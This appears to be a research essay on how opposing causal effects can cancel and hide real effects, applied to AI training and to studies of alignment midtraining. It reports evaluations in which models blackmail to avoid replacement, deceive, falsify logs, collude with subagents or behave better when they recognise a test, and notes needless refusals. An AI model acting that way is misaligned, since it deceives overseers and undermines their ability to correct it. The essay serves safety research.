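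Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, replies that rational numbers also have probability zero in a random draw from the number line. People still encounter them all the time because the numbers they encounter aren't drawn at random.

Whether the argument applies therefore depends on where the strengths come from. In an example of Steel's that Weinberger analyses, a city improves its roads, which leads people to drive faster and would cause more deaths. The city then hires just enough police to keep deaths at their old level. The number of police sets the strength of the link between better roads and speeding. Because the city chooses that number to hold deaths steady, the strengths no longer vary freely, and the dartboard argument fails.

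If nobody coordinates the strengths of the opposing effects, a cancellation would be a coincidence. Weinberger points out that a coincidence can be likely. Two coins that each land heads 90% of the time will probably both land heads, although neither influences the other.

### How often effects nearly cancel

Effects that nearly cancel can mislead a developer with finite data. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The total effect then lies within 0.1 of zero about one time in ten. In nearly half of those cases, the indirect effect is at least 0.2 in size, so the direct effect offsets at least half of it. Papineau calls exact cancellation a freak but considers approximate cancellation a real danger for researchers who work with samples.

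*Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2003) discusses a proof by James Robins and colleagues. It covers cases where researchers do not know the time order of the variables or may have missed a common cause. Under ordinary faithfulness, some methods will eventually find the right answer in these cases, but none can guarantee a low error rate at any sample size fixed in advance. However large the sample, some faithful systems are so close to an unfaithful one that researchers cannot reliably distinguish the two.

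Zhang and Spirtes restore the guarantee with a stronger assumption, strong faithfulness, under which every correlation exceeds some fixed number λ in absolute value unless the graph forces it to be zero. They also propose a milder assumption that allows weak effects but requires each correlation to be at least *k* times as large as the corresponding direct effect. If *k* were 0.5, a correlation of at most 0.02 would imply a direct effect of at most 0.04, in standardised units. Developers assume something like this when they infer a small effect from a small difference. But a direct effect of 0.40 and an indirect effect of −0.38 would also total 0.02, and the assumption would then be false for any *k* above 0.05.

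Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, calculated how often strong faithfulness fails. They generated random systems of ten variables, each directly linked to two others on average, with causal strengths between −1 and 1. The middle column below is a rough conversion of λ into a sample size.

| λ | Observations at which a correlation of λ becomes significant | Share of systems that violate strong faithfulness |
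|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | nearly all |
| 0.01 | 40,000 | about 90% |
| 0.001 | 4 million | about 70% |

These shares overstate the danger for a developer interested in one effect, because a system counts as a violation if any of its many correlations is too small, even when the correlation is small only because a causal link is weak.

Uhler and colleagues found that requiring every causal strength to be well away from zero removes most of the violations in graphs where only one route connects any two variables. The same requirement made hardly any difference in graphs where one variable affects another through many separate mediators, because even strong effects can cancel in so many ways. Training changes a model in many ways at once, so its graph probably looks more like the second kind.

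Developers have an advantage over researchers who only observe, because they know that the training came before the answers. Uhler and colleagues note that if the time order of three variables is known, each arrow can be tested separately without assuming faithfulness. Without the time order, a search for graphs could go wrong in Hesslow's example, where the pill and thrombosis would be uncorrelated with each other but both correlated with pregnancy. Papineau shows that the standard rules would then lead to the false conclusion that thrombosis affects pregnancy. With a well-measured mediator and no hidden common causes, developers can estimate the direct and indirect effects separately, without assuming that they don't cancel. Faithfulness still matters for any paths that nobody has thought to measure.

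### Systems that hold an outcome constant

Some systems keep a quantity steady whatever disturbs it. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulates a simple one, which works like a thermostat:

dO/dt = k(R − P)

P = O + D

P is the quantity the controller senses, such as room temperature, and R is its target, here zero. D is the disturbance, such as the weather, and O is the controller's output, such as heating. The output keeps rising while P is below the target and keeps falling while P is above it. Kennaway set *k* to 100, so the controller adjusted in about a hundredth of a second, while the disturbance drifted over about a second. A simulated run of 1,000 seconds gave these correlations:

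| Pair of variables | Causal connection | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and sensed quantity | Direct, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and sensed quantity | Direct | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and output | Only through the sensed quantity | −0.999 |

The correlations are near zero where there is a direct causal link and almost perfect where there is none. Someone who saw only these numbers might conclude that the weather does not affect the room and that the heating responds directly to the weather.

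All three figures follow from the equations. A quantity that stays within bounds passes each level about as often on the way up as on the way down, so its level is uncorrelated with its rate of change in the long run. Since R is zero, P is proportional to the rate of change of O, so the correlation between O and P is zero in the long run. Because D = P − O, the correlation between D and P then equals the standard deviation of P divided by that of D. With Kennaway's controller, the standard deviation of D was 23.2 times that of P, which gives a correlation of 1/23.2, or 0.043. The correlation between D and O is then −√(1 − 0.043²), or −0.999.

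Kennaway regards both small correlations as indistinguishable from zero. But the correlation between disturbance and sensed quantity is real and would be detectable in a long enough run, though a better controller would make it smaller. The correlation between output and sensed quantity would stay at zero however much data one collected, even if *k* changed. This independence therefore does not depend on a coincidental combination of strengths, so the probability-zero defence does not apply. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, argues that self-regulating systems violate faithfulness by design, and that their feedback differs from two paths that happen to cancel.

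Holding one quantity steady can change others. Kennaway observes that a candle placed next to a room thermostat leaves the thermostat's temperature unchanged but cools the rest of the room, because the heating turns down.

Andersen expects faithfulness to fail often in systems that survive by staying in balance. Sea slugs that live in estuaries, for example, face large swings in salinity. They can close off their outer covering, and two kinds of pump in their muscle cells balance the ions inside. Over the range of salinity they normally meet, the salt outside affects the salt inside in several ways but is uncorrelated with it. Slugs whose mechanisms balanced badly tended to die, so balanced ones are far more common than a random draw of causal strengths would suggest. Weinberger (in the 2017 paper) describes this as selection bias because biologists study only the animals that survived, and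 the correlation would return if they could include the others.

Data can also look unfaithful when the system is not. Andersen gives the example of a process that recovers from a disturbance in 50 milliseconds. An instrument that takes a reading every 500 milliseconds will miss the disturbance and the recovery.

### Training practices that can balance effects

Developers also watch certain scores and act when those scores change. The practices below are documented, but the claim that they produce null results in alignment evaluations is an inference.

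Cancellation can be a product of training when developers adjust the training data until a score recovers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that training GPT-3 on human preferences lowered its scores on several public benchmarks. They mixed in more training on ordinary pretraining text and tried different weights for it until they found one that reversed the declines on two reading tests with little effect on the main objective. Anyone who compared only the first and last scores on those tests could have concluded that preference training does not affect reading.

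Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes choosing the mix of safety data and ordinary data to balance unsafe answers against needless refusals. The safety data included harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Suppose 5,000 safety examples raise a model's rate of needless refusals by four points, and the developers add such harmless prompts until the rate returns to where it started, which takes 2,000 of them. The finished dataset has no net effect on needless refusals, but each of its two parts changes the rate by four points, in opposite directions.

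A second practice is to penalise the model for moving away from its original version. Training then maximises

reward − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the old model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a fixed β, the penalty acts like a spring: it makes changes smaller but does not remove them. A null result could then mean that the penalty was too strong for the training to show what it can do. The divergence also limits how much behaviour can have changed. On any one prompt, the probability of refusing can differ by at most √(KL/2), which is 10 percentage points for a divergence of 0.02. Above a divergence of 2, the limit exceeds 100 points and rules nothing out.

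In some training, a feedback controller adjusts the penalty's weight, β. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes raising β when the divergence is above a chosen target and lowering it when the divergence is below. In theory, the best model under this objective depends only on the ratio of the reward to β. If a developer doubled every reward, the controller would end up doubling β, and training would arrive at the same model. An experiment on reward strength would therefore find no effect on any behaviour, even though stronger rewards do push the model further when β is fixed. The only trace of the effect would be the higher β in the training record.

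Developers also choose among checkpoints and runs. Ouyang and colleagues picked the final version of their supervised model by its score from a reward model. Suppose a training method lowers a safety score by three points on average, with a standard deviation of four points between runs. About 23% of runs will show no loss. A developer who does ten runs has a 92% chance of getting at least one such run, and may release that one and report that safety did not suffer. That may be true of the released model, but the method still lowers the score on average. Including the discarded runs would show a loss of about three points.

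### Self-repair as an analogy

Language models can also compensate for damage without anyone adjusting them. To find out what a component does, researchers often ablate it, which means replacing its output with zero or a typical value. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that ablating one attention layer often caused later layers to change their contributions in a way that made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network during training and might have taught it to cope with missing parts. A researcher who ablated an important layer and saw little change in the answer could wrongly conclude that the layer did nothing.

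Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect in several families of models when they ablated single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The repair was usually incomplete, varied a lot between prompts and sometimes overshot. Part of it came from a normalisation step that rescales the model's internal activations. Removing one head's output can make the total smaller, and the rescaling then enlarges everything that remains, which compensates for the loss without any mechanism that detects it.

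Self-repair shows that parts of a model can offset each other without a developer balancing them. It is not evidence that they offset the effects of training in the same way, because ablation leaves the weights fixed, while training changes them. Since self-repair is mostly partial and uneven, a similar process in training would be more likely to shrink an effect than cancel it exactly.

### Conditions under which a zero average means no effect

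A zero average implies no effect on any unit if the intervention cannot make any unit worse. This condition is called monotonicity, and in symbols it is τᵢ ≥ 0 for every *i*. The proof takes two lines:

If some unit *j* had τⱼ > 0, then τ = (1/N) Σ τᵢ ≥ τⱼ/N > 0.

So if τ = 0, then τᵢ = 0 for every *i*.

Real evaluations give an interval instead of an exact zero, but monotonicity still limits how many prompts can have gained a lot. In the example with 500 prompts, the 90% interval had an upper end of +2.5 points. If no prompt can get worse and the true average gain is at most 2.5 points, at most 5% of prompts can have gained 50 points or more, since a larger share would push the average above 2.5.

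A similar condition rules out cancellation between paths. In the simple model, if neither *ab* nor *c* is negative, their sum is zero only if both are zero. With more paths, the effect of each path is the product of the strengths of its links, so a path with two negative links has a positive effect.

The same reasoning works without the additive model if opening a path never lowers any unit's outcome, whichever other paths are open. Training then cannot lower any unit's outcome, so monotonicity holds, and a zero average effect implies that no unit's outcome changed. Each unit's outcome with only some paths open lies between its outcomes with none open and with all open. Since those two are equal, opening any combination of paths makes no difference, so no path is active. A positive average effect for each path isn't enough, because a path could still harm some units.

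Both conditions are easiest to defend when the mechanism guarantees them. Suppose a company leaves its model unchanged and adds a filter that can only replace an answer with a refusal. On a test of dangerous requests that counts every refusal as a pass, the filter cannot turn a pass into a failure. If the pass rate does not change, the filter changed no result on that test. The guarantee no longer holds if the test includes harmless questions, which the filter could wrongly block.

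Training doesn't guarantee this, because every prompt shares the same weights. A developer can look for evidence against monotonicity by checking whether any prompt's pass rate fell by more than chance would explain. If the average change is zero and the excess churn is clearly positive, monotonicity is false, since losses on some prompts must have offset gains on others. The steering vectors that Braun and colleagues tested moved many questions the wrong way, which suggests that developers should check monotonicity before assuming it for interventions inside a model.

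To check the paths, a developer can list the mediators that the training is likely to affect and vary each one separately to find the sign of its effect. For example, safety training might raise refusals of dangerous requests by making a model better at recognising them and better at following its developer's rules. If the training also made the model more eager to finish tasks, that would lower refusals, so the signs would conflict. Because the list can never be complete, this method can support the same-sign condition but can't prove it.

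### Breaking a cancellation

Effects that cancel under one set of conditions usually stop cancelling under others. Weinberger therefore recommends studying the same variables in varied settings, but warns that a cancellation can mislead researchers until they do.

Varying the dose is the simplest change, but it works only if the paths respond to it differently. If both effects double when the amount of training data doubles, they still cancel. Suppose instead that one path raises refusals of dangerous requests by an amount that levels off, while another lowers them in proportion to the data:

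| Amount of training data | Path that levels off | Proportional path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | +6.7 | −5 | +1.7 points |
| Original | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Double | +13.3 | −20 | −6.7 points |

A developer who tested only the original amount would find nothing.

Changing one ingredient at a time is more reliable, because it can alter one path without altering the other. In the example with 5,000 safety examples and 2,000 harmless ones, doubling only the safety examples would raise needless refusals by another four points, if the effect stays proportional. Readjusting the rest of the mixture would restore the balance the developers are trying to break. For the same reason, they should hold β constant in an experiment on reward strength.

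If the average score might look unchanged because of how runs or checkpoints were selected, researchers can report every run or choose a checkpoint by a rule that ignores that score. Testing during training can also help, because measuring only the finished model would miss a score that falls early and later recovers.

Kennaway describes a more direct check, the Test for the Controlled Variable. A researcher disturbs something that should affect an outcome. If the outcome barely moves, the researcher looks for another quantity that changed to oppose the disturbance. In training, that could be the penalty coefficient, the data mixture or the number of discarded checkpoints, all of which a developer can record.

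Developers should also measure related behaviour that nobody used to adjust the training or select the model. A refusal rate that stayed level on the company's usual test may have changed on a new one. If the new score also stays level across doses, mixtures and unselected runs, opposing effects would have to cancel in every one of those conditions. With enough data in each, the simpler explanation is that the training has little or no effect on that behaviour.

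## Applying the checks to a published null on alignment midtraining

Alignment midtraining trains a model on documents about how AI systems behave, after general pretraining and before the model learns to act as an assistant. The documents resemble articles, stories and research papers. Supporters hope that a model trained on many accounts of well-behaved AI will behave well itself. The corresponding worry, called self-fulfilling misalignment, is that the internet's many accounts of treacherous AI make models more treacherous.

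### The original positive result

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on another 50 billion tokens. They tested the models on 4,174 questions that Claude wrote based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation facing an AI and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the AI's own.

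For 2,671 of these questions, they also generated thousands of documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes one of the two actions. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

The documents made up about 1% of the training text. On the questions with matching documents, the model trained without the documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Documents about aligned AI lowered this to 9%, and documents about misaligned AI raised it to 51%. On the textbook questions, the aligned documents lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, while the misaligned ones left it at 40%.

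All the models then went through the same post-training on conversations and preference pairs, which included some safety examples. Tice and colleagues also trained versions that were given the documents only during midtraining. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents, when the prompt identified the model as an AI.

| Documents in training | Before post-training | After post-training |
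|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |

The two midtraining-only versions were 61 points apart before post-training and 27 points apart afterwards, so the effect shrank but persisted. The last row has a stranger result: a model trained on misaligned documents throughout ended up choosing the misaligned action less often than a model trained on none. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

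The researchers trained each version only once, because a single run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours. They used no reinforcement learning, and their models were too weak for agentic tests.

### OpenAI's three runs

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Tomek Korbak and colleagues, March 2026) tested the method under conditions closer to those of a commercial model. The researchers started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, and made three versions. They trained the first on 230,000 of the aligned documents, or about 340 million tokens, and the second on the same number of misaligned documents. The third skipped this stage.

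All three versions then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. OpenAI left out safety training, which could have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents. The three versions did about equally well on tests of science and programming.

The question-answering tests reused the two-option questions. As expected, the version trained on aligned documents did best, the version trained on misaligned documents did worst, and the version trained on neither fell in between. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. OpenAI writes in its introduction that effects close to the training documents tend to disappear after reasoning training. But it still describes a clear difference in its detailed results, so "disappear" seems too strong.

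The seven chat tests covered behaviour such as deception in conversations drawn from real ChatGPT traffic and willingness to blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The two versions trained on documents scored about the same on five of the tests. The version trained on aligned documents did better on blackmail, while the one trained on misaligned documents did better on the Alignment Generalization Benchmark, which tests concern for human well-being in difficult trade-offs. Both versions equalled or beat the version without documents on all seven tests, and beat it substantially on the blackmail test and the benchmark.

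The agentic tests measured covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible programming tasks. The version trained on aligned documents scored highest on two tests, Subagent Collusion and Log Falsification, and lowest on another, Long Document Verification. The three versions' average scores across the agentic tests did not differ significantly.

### Two comparisons with different answers

The version without documents is an untreated control, not a placebo. It differs from the version with aligned documents in the amount of training, the style and subject of the text, and how the AIs in the documents behave. The version with misaligned documents is a much closer match, because its documents have the same length, style and subject as the aligned ones and differ mainly in which action the AI takes.

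Let A, M and N be the scores with aligned documents, misaligned documents and none. The benefit of adding the aligned documents is A − N, and it has two parts:

A − N = [(A + M)/2 − N] + (A − M)/2

The bracketed term is the average effect of the two sets of documents. The other term is half the difference made by the choices they depict. Suppose N is 70% and A and M are both 78%. Then A − M is zero, although adding the aligned documents improved the score by eight points.

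OpenAI's chat results follow this pattern. A − M was close to zero on most tests, and A − N was zero or positive on all of them. A − M is the comparison for testing whether models imitate the AIs in their training text, and it gives little sign here that they do. A company deciding whether to add the aligned documents should look at A − N, which shows some benefit in chat. OpenAI concludes that the aligned documents "did not meaningfully improve" the model's alignment. That conclusion fits the agentic results and A − M better than it fits A − N in chat.

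The experiment cannot show whether the benefit in chat came from the subject of the documents, because 340 million tokens of unrelated fiction and journalism might have had the same effect. A fourth version trained on such text would have distinguished these explanations.

### Uptake, precision and coverage

The documents still influenced the model's choices in question answering after reinforcement learning, so a failed training run does not explain the null results elsewhere. The other tests could detect a change, since OpenAI found that additional reinforcement learning affected the chat and agentic scores more than the documents did. This is only a rough positive control, because reinforcement learning may have changed the model far more than the documents plausibly could.

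The null is weakest on precision, because OpenAI trained one model per version and gave no margin within which it would call two versions equivalent. Testing on more prompts would not help, because it would not measure the variation between training runs.

Another midtraining experiment suggests that this variation can be large. Baines and colleagues trained four control versions of Gemma 3 27B that differed only in how much unrelated text they saw in midtraining. After the same fine-tuning, they followed a set of rules 26% to 43% of the time, with no consistent trend. If that spread is mostly chance, a comparison of one run with another would have a 95% interval of about ±21 points. An average over several tests probably varies less than a single task, but we can't tell from OpenAI's data how much less.

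The agentic tests also resemble the documents less closely than the two-option questions do, which matters for coverage. The documents describe an AI facing a stark choice between good and bad conduct, and the two-option questions present the same kind of choice. In an agentic test, the model has to notice the opportunity to misbehave while working on something else. A model could have learned how an AI should answer the questions without acting that way during a task.

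Coverage also includes the sequence of training stages. Commercial models normally receive safety training, and these three did not. Omitting it isolates the documents' own effect, but the experiment therefore could not detect a benefit that appears only when safety training follows.

### Differences between the tests

The mixed agentic results could reflect either cancellation or chance. The aligned documents seem to have helped on two tests and hurt on a third, but chance alone would produce something similar. If there were six tests and the documents had no effect, each of the three versions would on average come first on two and last on two. OpenAI reports no statistical test of whether the effects differed between evaluations, and with one run per version such a test would have little power.

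The chat tests are a better place to look for opposite effects, because OpenAI singled out two clear differences between the sets of documents, one in each direction. If these differences are real, averaging the blackmail and Alignment Generalization Benchmark scores would hide them. They might arise because the documents mostly contain scenes of AIs tempted to deceive or seize power, which have more in common with blackmail than with weighing long-term human welfare. However, that explanation came after the results, and it would not account for the misaligned documents doing better on the benchmark.

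### Possible paths

OpenAI offers two hypotheses about how the documents might work but tested neither. The first is that both sets of documents may make alignment failures more salient to the model, so that it needs fewer examples to learn good behaviour from reinforcement learning. The second is evaluation awareness, since documents about AI safety might teach a model to recognise tests and behave better in them without improving its behaviour in ordinary use. The second hypothesis is at least plausible, because one of the documents OpenAI prints is a made-up news report about researchers studying an AI in a controlled experiment.

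Salience could cancel imitation in M, the version trained on misaligned documents. If imitating bad AIs lowered M's score by four points and salience raised it by four, M would score the same as the version trained without documents. In A, the version trained on aligned documents, both would raise the score, so A would score eight points higher than M. A and M scored nearly the same on most chat tests, which is evidence against a strong imitation effect if salience is equally strong in both versions.

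The salience effect need not be equally strong for both kinds of documents. Suppose imitation adds four points with aligned documents and subtracts four with misaligned ones, while salience adds three points with aligned documents and 11 with misaligned ones. Both versions would then improve by seven points. This would require a coincidence, and there is no direct evidence for it. But in the last row of the original study's table, misaligned documents somehow made the model better behaved after post-training, which is a reason not to dismiss the possibility.

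Evaluation awareness is harder to rule out, because it could raise both A and M, which would explain their whole advantage in chat over the version with no documents. Ruling it out would require measuring how often each version recognises a test and comparing the versions with recognition held fixed.

### Tice's reply

Cameron Tice replied to the post with a more favourable reading of the same results. In this reading, the effects on questions close to the documents had persisted through heavy reinforcement learning, and the model's capabilities had not declined. The chat scores had improved, especially early in reinforcement learning, and so had scores on some of the agentic tests that the documents targeted more directly. Tice also pointed out that the dataset had taken about three days to make and was meant to answer a narrow question.

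Tice agreed with OpenAI on the main negative points, that there was no broad reduction in scheming and that moving from descriptions to agentic behaviour seemed hard. Tice also thought the similar gains from both sets of documents pointed to salience more than to the model adopting the character of the AIs described.

The claim about targeted agentic tests is the weakest, because it rests on a few favourable results selected from single runs. The early advantage in chat is more interesting, because if the documents help a model learn faster from reinforcement learning, the benefit should be largest early and shrink as the model trained without them catches up.

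### Documents followed by alignment training

Two Anthropic studies from May 2026 found much larger benefits with different documents and different later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a model spec, a written description of how a model should behave and why. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary conversations that followed the spec.

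In their test of agentic misalignment, the model acts as an email agent at a company. It learns that it may be replaced and could prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking company information. Combining the documents with fine-tuning reduced misaligned behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, averaged over four training seeds. Fine-tuning alone, with examples that included written reasoning, left misaligned behaviour at 48% and 14%. The documents alone also fell well short of the combined result.

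This offers a possible explanation for OpenAI's null, since its models were trained on documents but had no alignment training afterwards. The missing stage may not be the reason, though, because Li and colleagues also used different documents, models and a different test, and they did not follow the fine-tuning with large-scale reinforcement learning. They also found that, with enough fine-tuning examples containing written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them, although both rates were by then so close to zero that the test had little room to show a difference.

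*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a benefit without any fine-tuning aimed at alignment. The researchers trained a Claude base model on documents about Anthropic's constitution (its description of Claude's intended character) and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. After a small amount of generic chat training, the model's blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% for a model that wasn't trained on the documents. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the improvement from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

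Kutasov and colleagues compared documents with no documents, which corresponds to A − N. Blackmail is also one of the two tests on which OpenAI's documents helped most. The two results therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Part of the remaining difference may come from the reinforcement learning, which targeted harmlessness in one case and problem-solving in the other.

### How little later data it takes to undo the effect

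In September 2026 Baines and colleagues tested how well the effects of midtraining hold up, using an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of midtraining documents described AI dispatchers who follow a charter of rules about skill and fair turns. A second described dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew, and the control used unrelated text. All the models then trained on 8,192 example decisions in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest. They were tested on cases where it was not.

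The table gives the share of decisions in which GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, followed the charter after 190 million tokens of midtraining. In the last column, 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, favoured the cheapest crew over the one the charter required.

| Midtraining documents | All examples fit both motives | 2% of examples favour the cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
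| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% |
| Cheapest crew | 5% | 0% |

With purely ambiguous examples, the charter documents had a 53-point advantage over unrelated text, so the effect came from their content and not from extra training in general. Including 2% conflicting examples reduced that advantage to eight points. More midtraining barely helped, and even a model trained on a billion tokens followed the charter 17% of the time after the same fine-tuning.

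In conversation, the two charter models from the table were nearly indistinguishable. They knew the rules about equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred rules to profit. The question-answering tests in OpenAI's experiment may likewise show that a model absorbed the documents without showing that it will act on them.

The type of later training also mattered. Baines and colleagues report that in another model, Gemma 4 26B, charter documents raised rule-following by 34 points over the control after supervised fine-tuning, though their full table implies a gap of 20 points. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gap was eight points. When they let the model reason in writing, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still chose the cheaper crew. OpenAI's models also went through reinforcement learning on tasks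 that did not reward the behaviour in the documents, so a similar loss of the documents' effect would not be surprising.

Descriptions were also less effective than demonstrations. A 12-billion-parameter model followed the charter 65% of the time with the usual documents, about half of which worked through an example decision, and 37% of the time with documents that only discussed the rules. The control followed it 22% of the time.

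Baines and colleagues also tried to reproduce the results of Li and colleagues. On Qwen2.5-32B, the documents and fine-tuning together reduced agentic misalignment to 6%. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the spec, it rose to 31%, but midtraining still gave considerable protection, since the rate without the documents was 65%. In a simpler experiment on six models, they tested whether the documents made fine-tuning more effective, beyond what each did alone. This interaction was clearly positive in six of twelve comparisons, marginal in one and not significant in five.

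Most of these results come from one training run per condition, and the trading world is artificial. The largest differences are much larger than any likely variation between runs, but the eight-point gaps may not be.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, including Tice and Korbak, 2026) found that the outcome can depend on model size. The researchers used midtraining to teach a model that unsafe behaviour belongs only in a quarantine mode, marked by an invented word, and then trained it on harmful advice within that mode. On broad tests outside the mode, a 120-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 17% of the time, compared with 41% for a model that had the same harmful training and instructions but no midtraining. The result did not hold reliably in models from the same family with 30 and 550 billion parameters. A null or positive result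 at one size may therefore be weak evidence about another.

### What the null result supports

OpenAI's experiment is reasonable evidence against a large, general benefit from this recipe. If 340 million tokens of these documents, followed by reasoning training alone, made a model of this size far better behaved in agentic tests, the average scores would probably have improved noticeably. The experiment also shows that success on questions resembling the documents does not guarantee success on realistic tasks.

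The null result does not establish that the three versions are equivalent in agentic tests, because single runs cannot rule out effects of several points in either direction. It also does not show that the documents had no effect on chat behaviour, where the versions trained on them did as well as or better than the version without. It provides little evidence about alignment midtraining that uses other documents or is followed by alignment training. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, lists other kinds of documents to try, and suggests that 340 million tokens may not have been enough.

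The timing of the documents may also matter. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) notes that documents a model sees last may have an unusually strong effect, but that mixing them in throughout pretraining might work better still. The original study's results fit both suggestions. Before post-training, adding aligned documents at the very end of training gave the lowest rate of misaligned choices (0.9%, compared with 9.2% for documents used throughout). After post-training, the rate was 14.4% for documents added at the end and 12.4% for documents used throughout.

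OpenAI describes the effect as fading when the tests move further from the documents. That is different from fading during later training, where post-training removes an effect that existed at first. A developer would need different documents if the effect never reached agentic behaviour, but would need to change post-training if the effect was there and then faded. Developers cannot distinguish these cases using only scores from the end of training.

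### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would give four versions of the model the same amount of midtraining. One would train on the aligned documents, one on the misaligned documents, one on documents about AI safety in which no AI makes a choice, and one on unrelated text in the same style. Comparing the first two would measure the effect of the depicted behaviour, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of the subject alone, which is what the salience hypothesis is about.

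Before reinforcement learning, the researchers would give half of the models in each group alignment fine-tuning and the other half an equal amount of neutral fine-tuning. If the documents work only in combination with alignment fine-tuning, their advantage over unrelated text should be larger in the models that received it.

They would run the same chat and agentic tests several times: after midtraining and just enough chat training to make the model usable, again after fine-tuning, and at regular points during reinforcement learning. Before seeing any results, they would declare a margin and rank the tests by how closely they resemble the documents. They would also record how often each version recognises a test, and repeat some tests with that recognition suppressed. The possible explanations predict different results:

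| Explanation | Aligned minus misaligned, early | Aligned minus misaligned, at the end | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect faded | Clearly positive | Within the margin | The gap shrinks from one checkpoint to the next |
| The effect never reached these tests | Within the margin | Within the margin | The gap persists on questions close to the documents |
| Opposite effects cancelled | Any size | Average within the margin | Opposite effects on groups of tests chosen in advance, or a gap that appears when recognition is suppressed |
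| The data were too few | Interval wider than the margin | Interval wider than the margin | More training runs narrow the interval |

Each version needs several complete runs, with new seeds from midtraining onwards. If two versions have the same true average score and the standard deviation between runs is four points, about 11 runs of each would give an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than five points. With four versions and two kinds of fine-tuning, that is 88 runs.

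Few laboratories would do this with a frontier model, but all the runs could start from one pretrained model of moderate size. It should not be too small, because Baines and colleagues found that midtraining affected a 12-billion-parameter model but had no effect on a four-billion-parameter one at any dose they tried. Given how much O'Brien and colleagues' results changed with size, the researchers should then repeat the most informative comparisons on at least one larger model.
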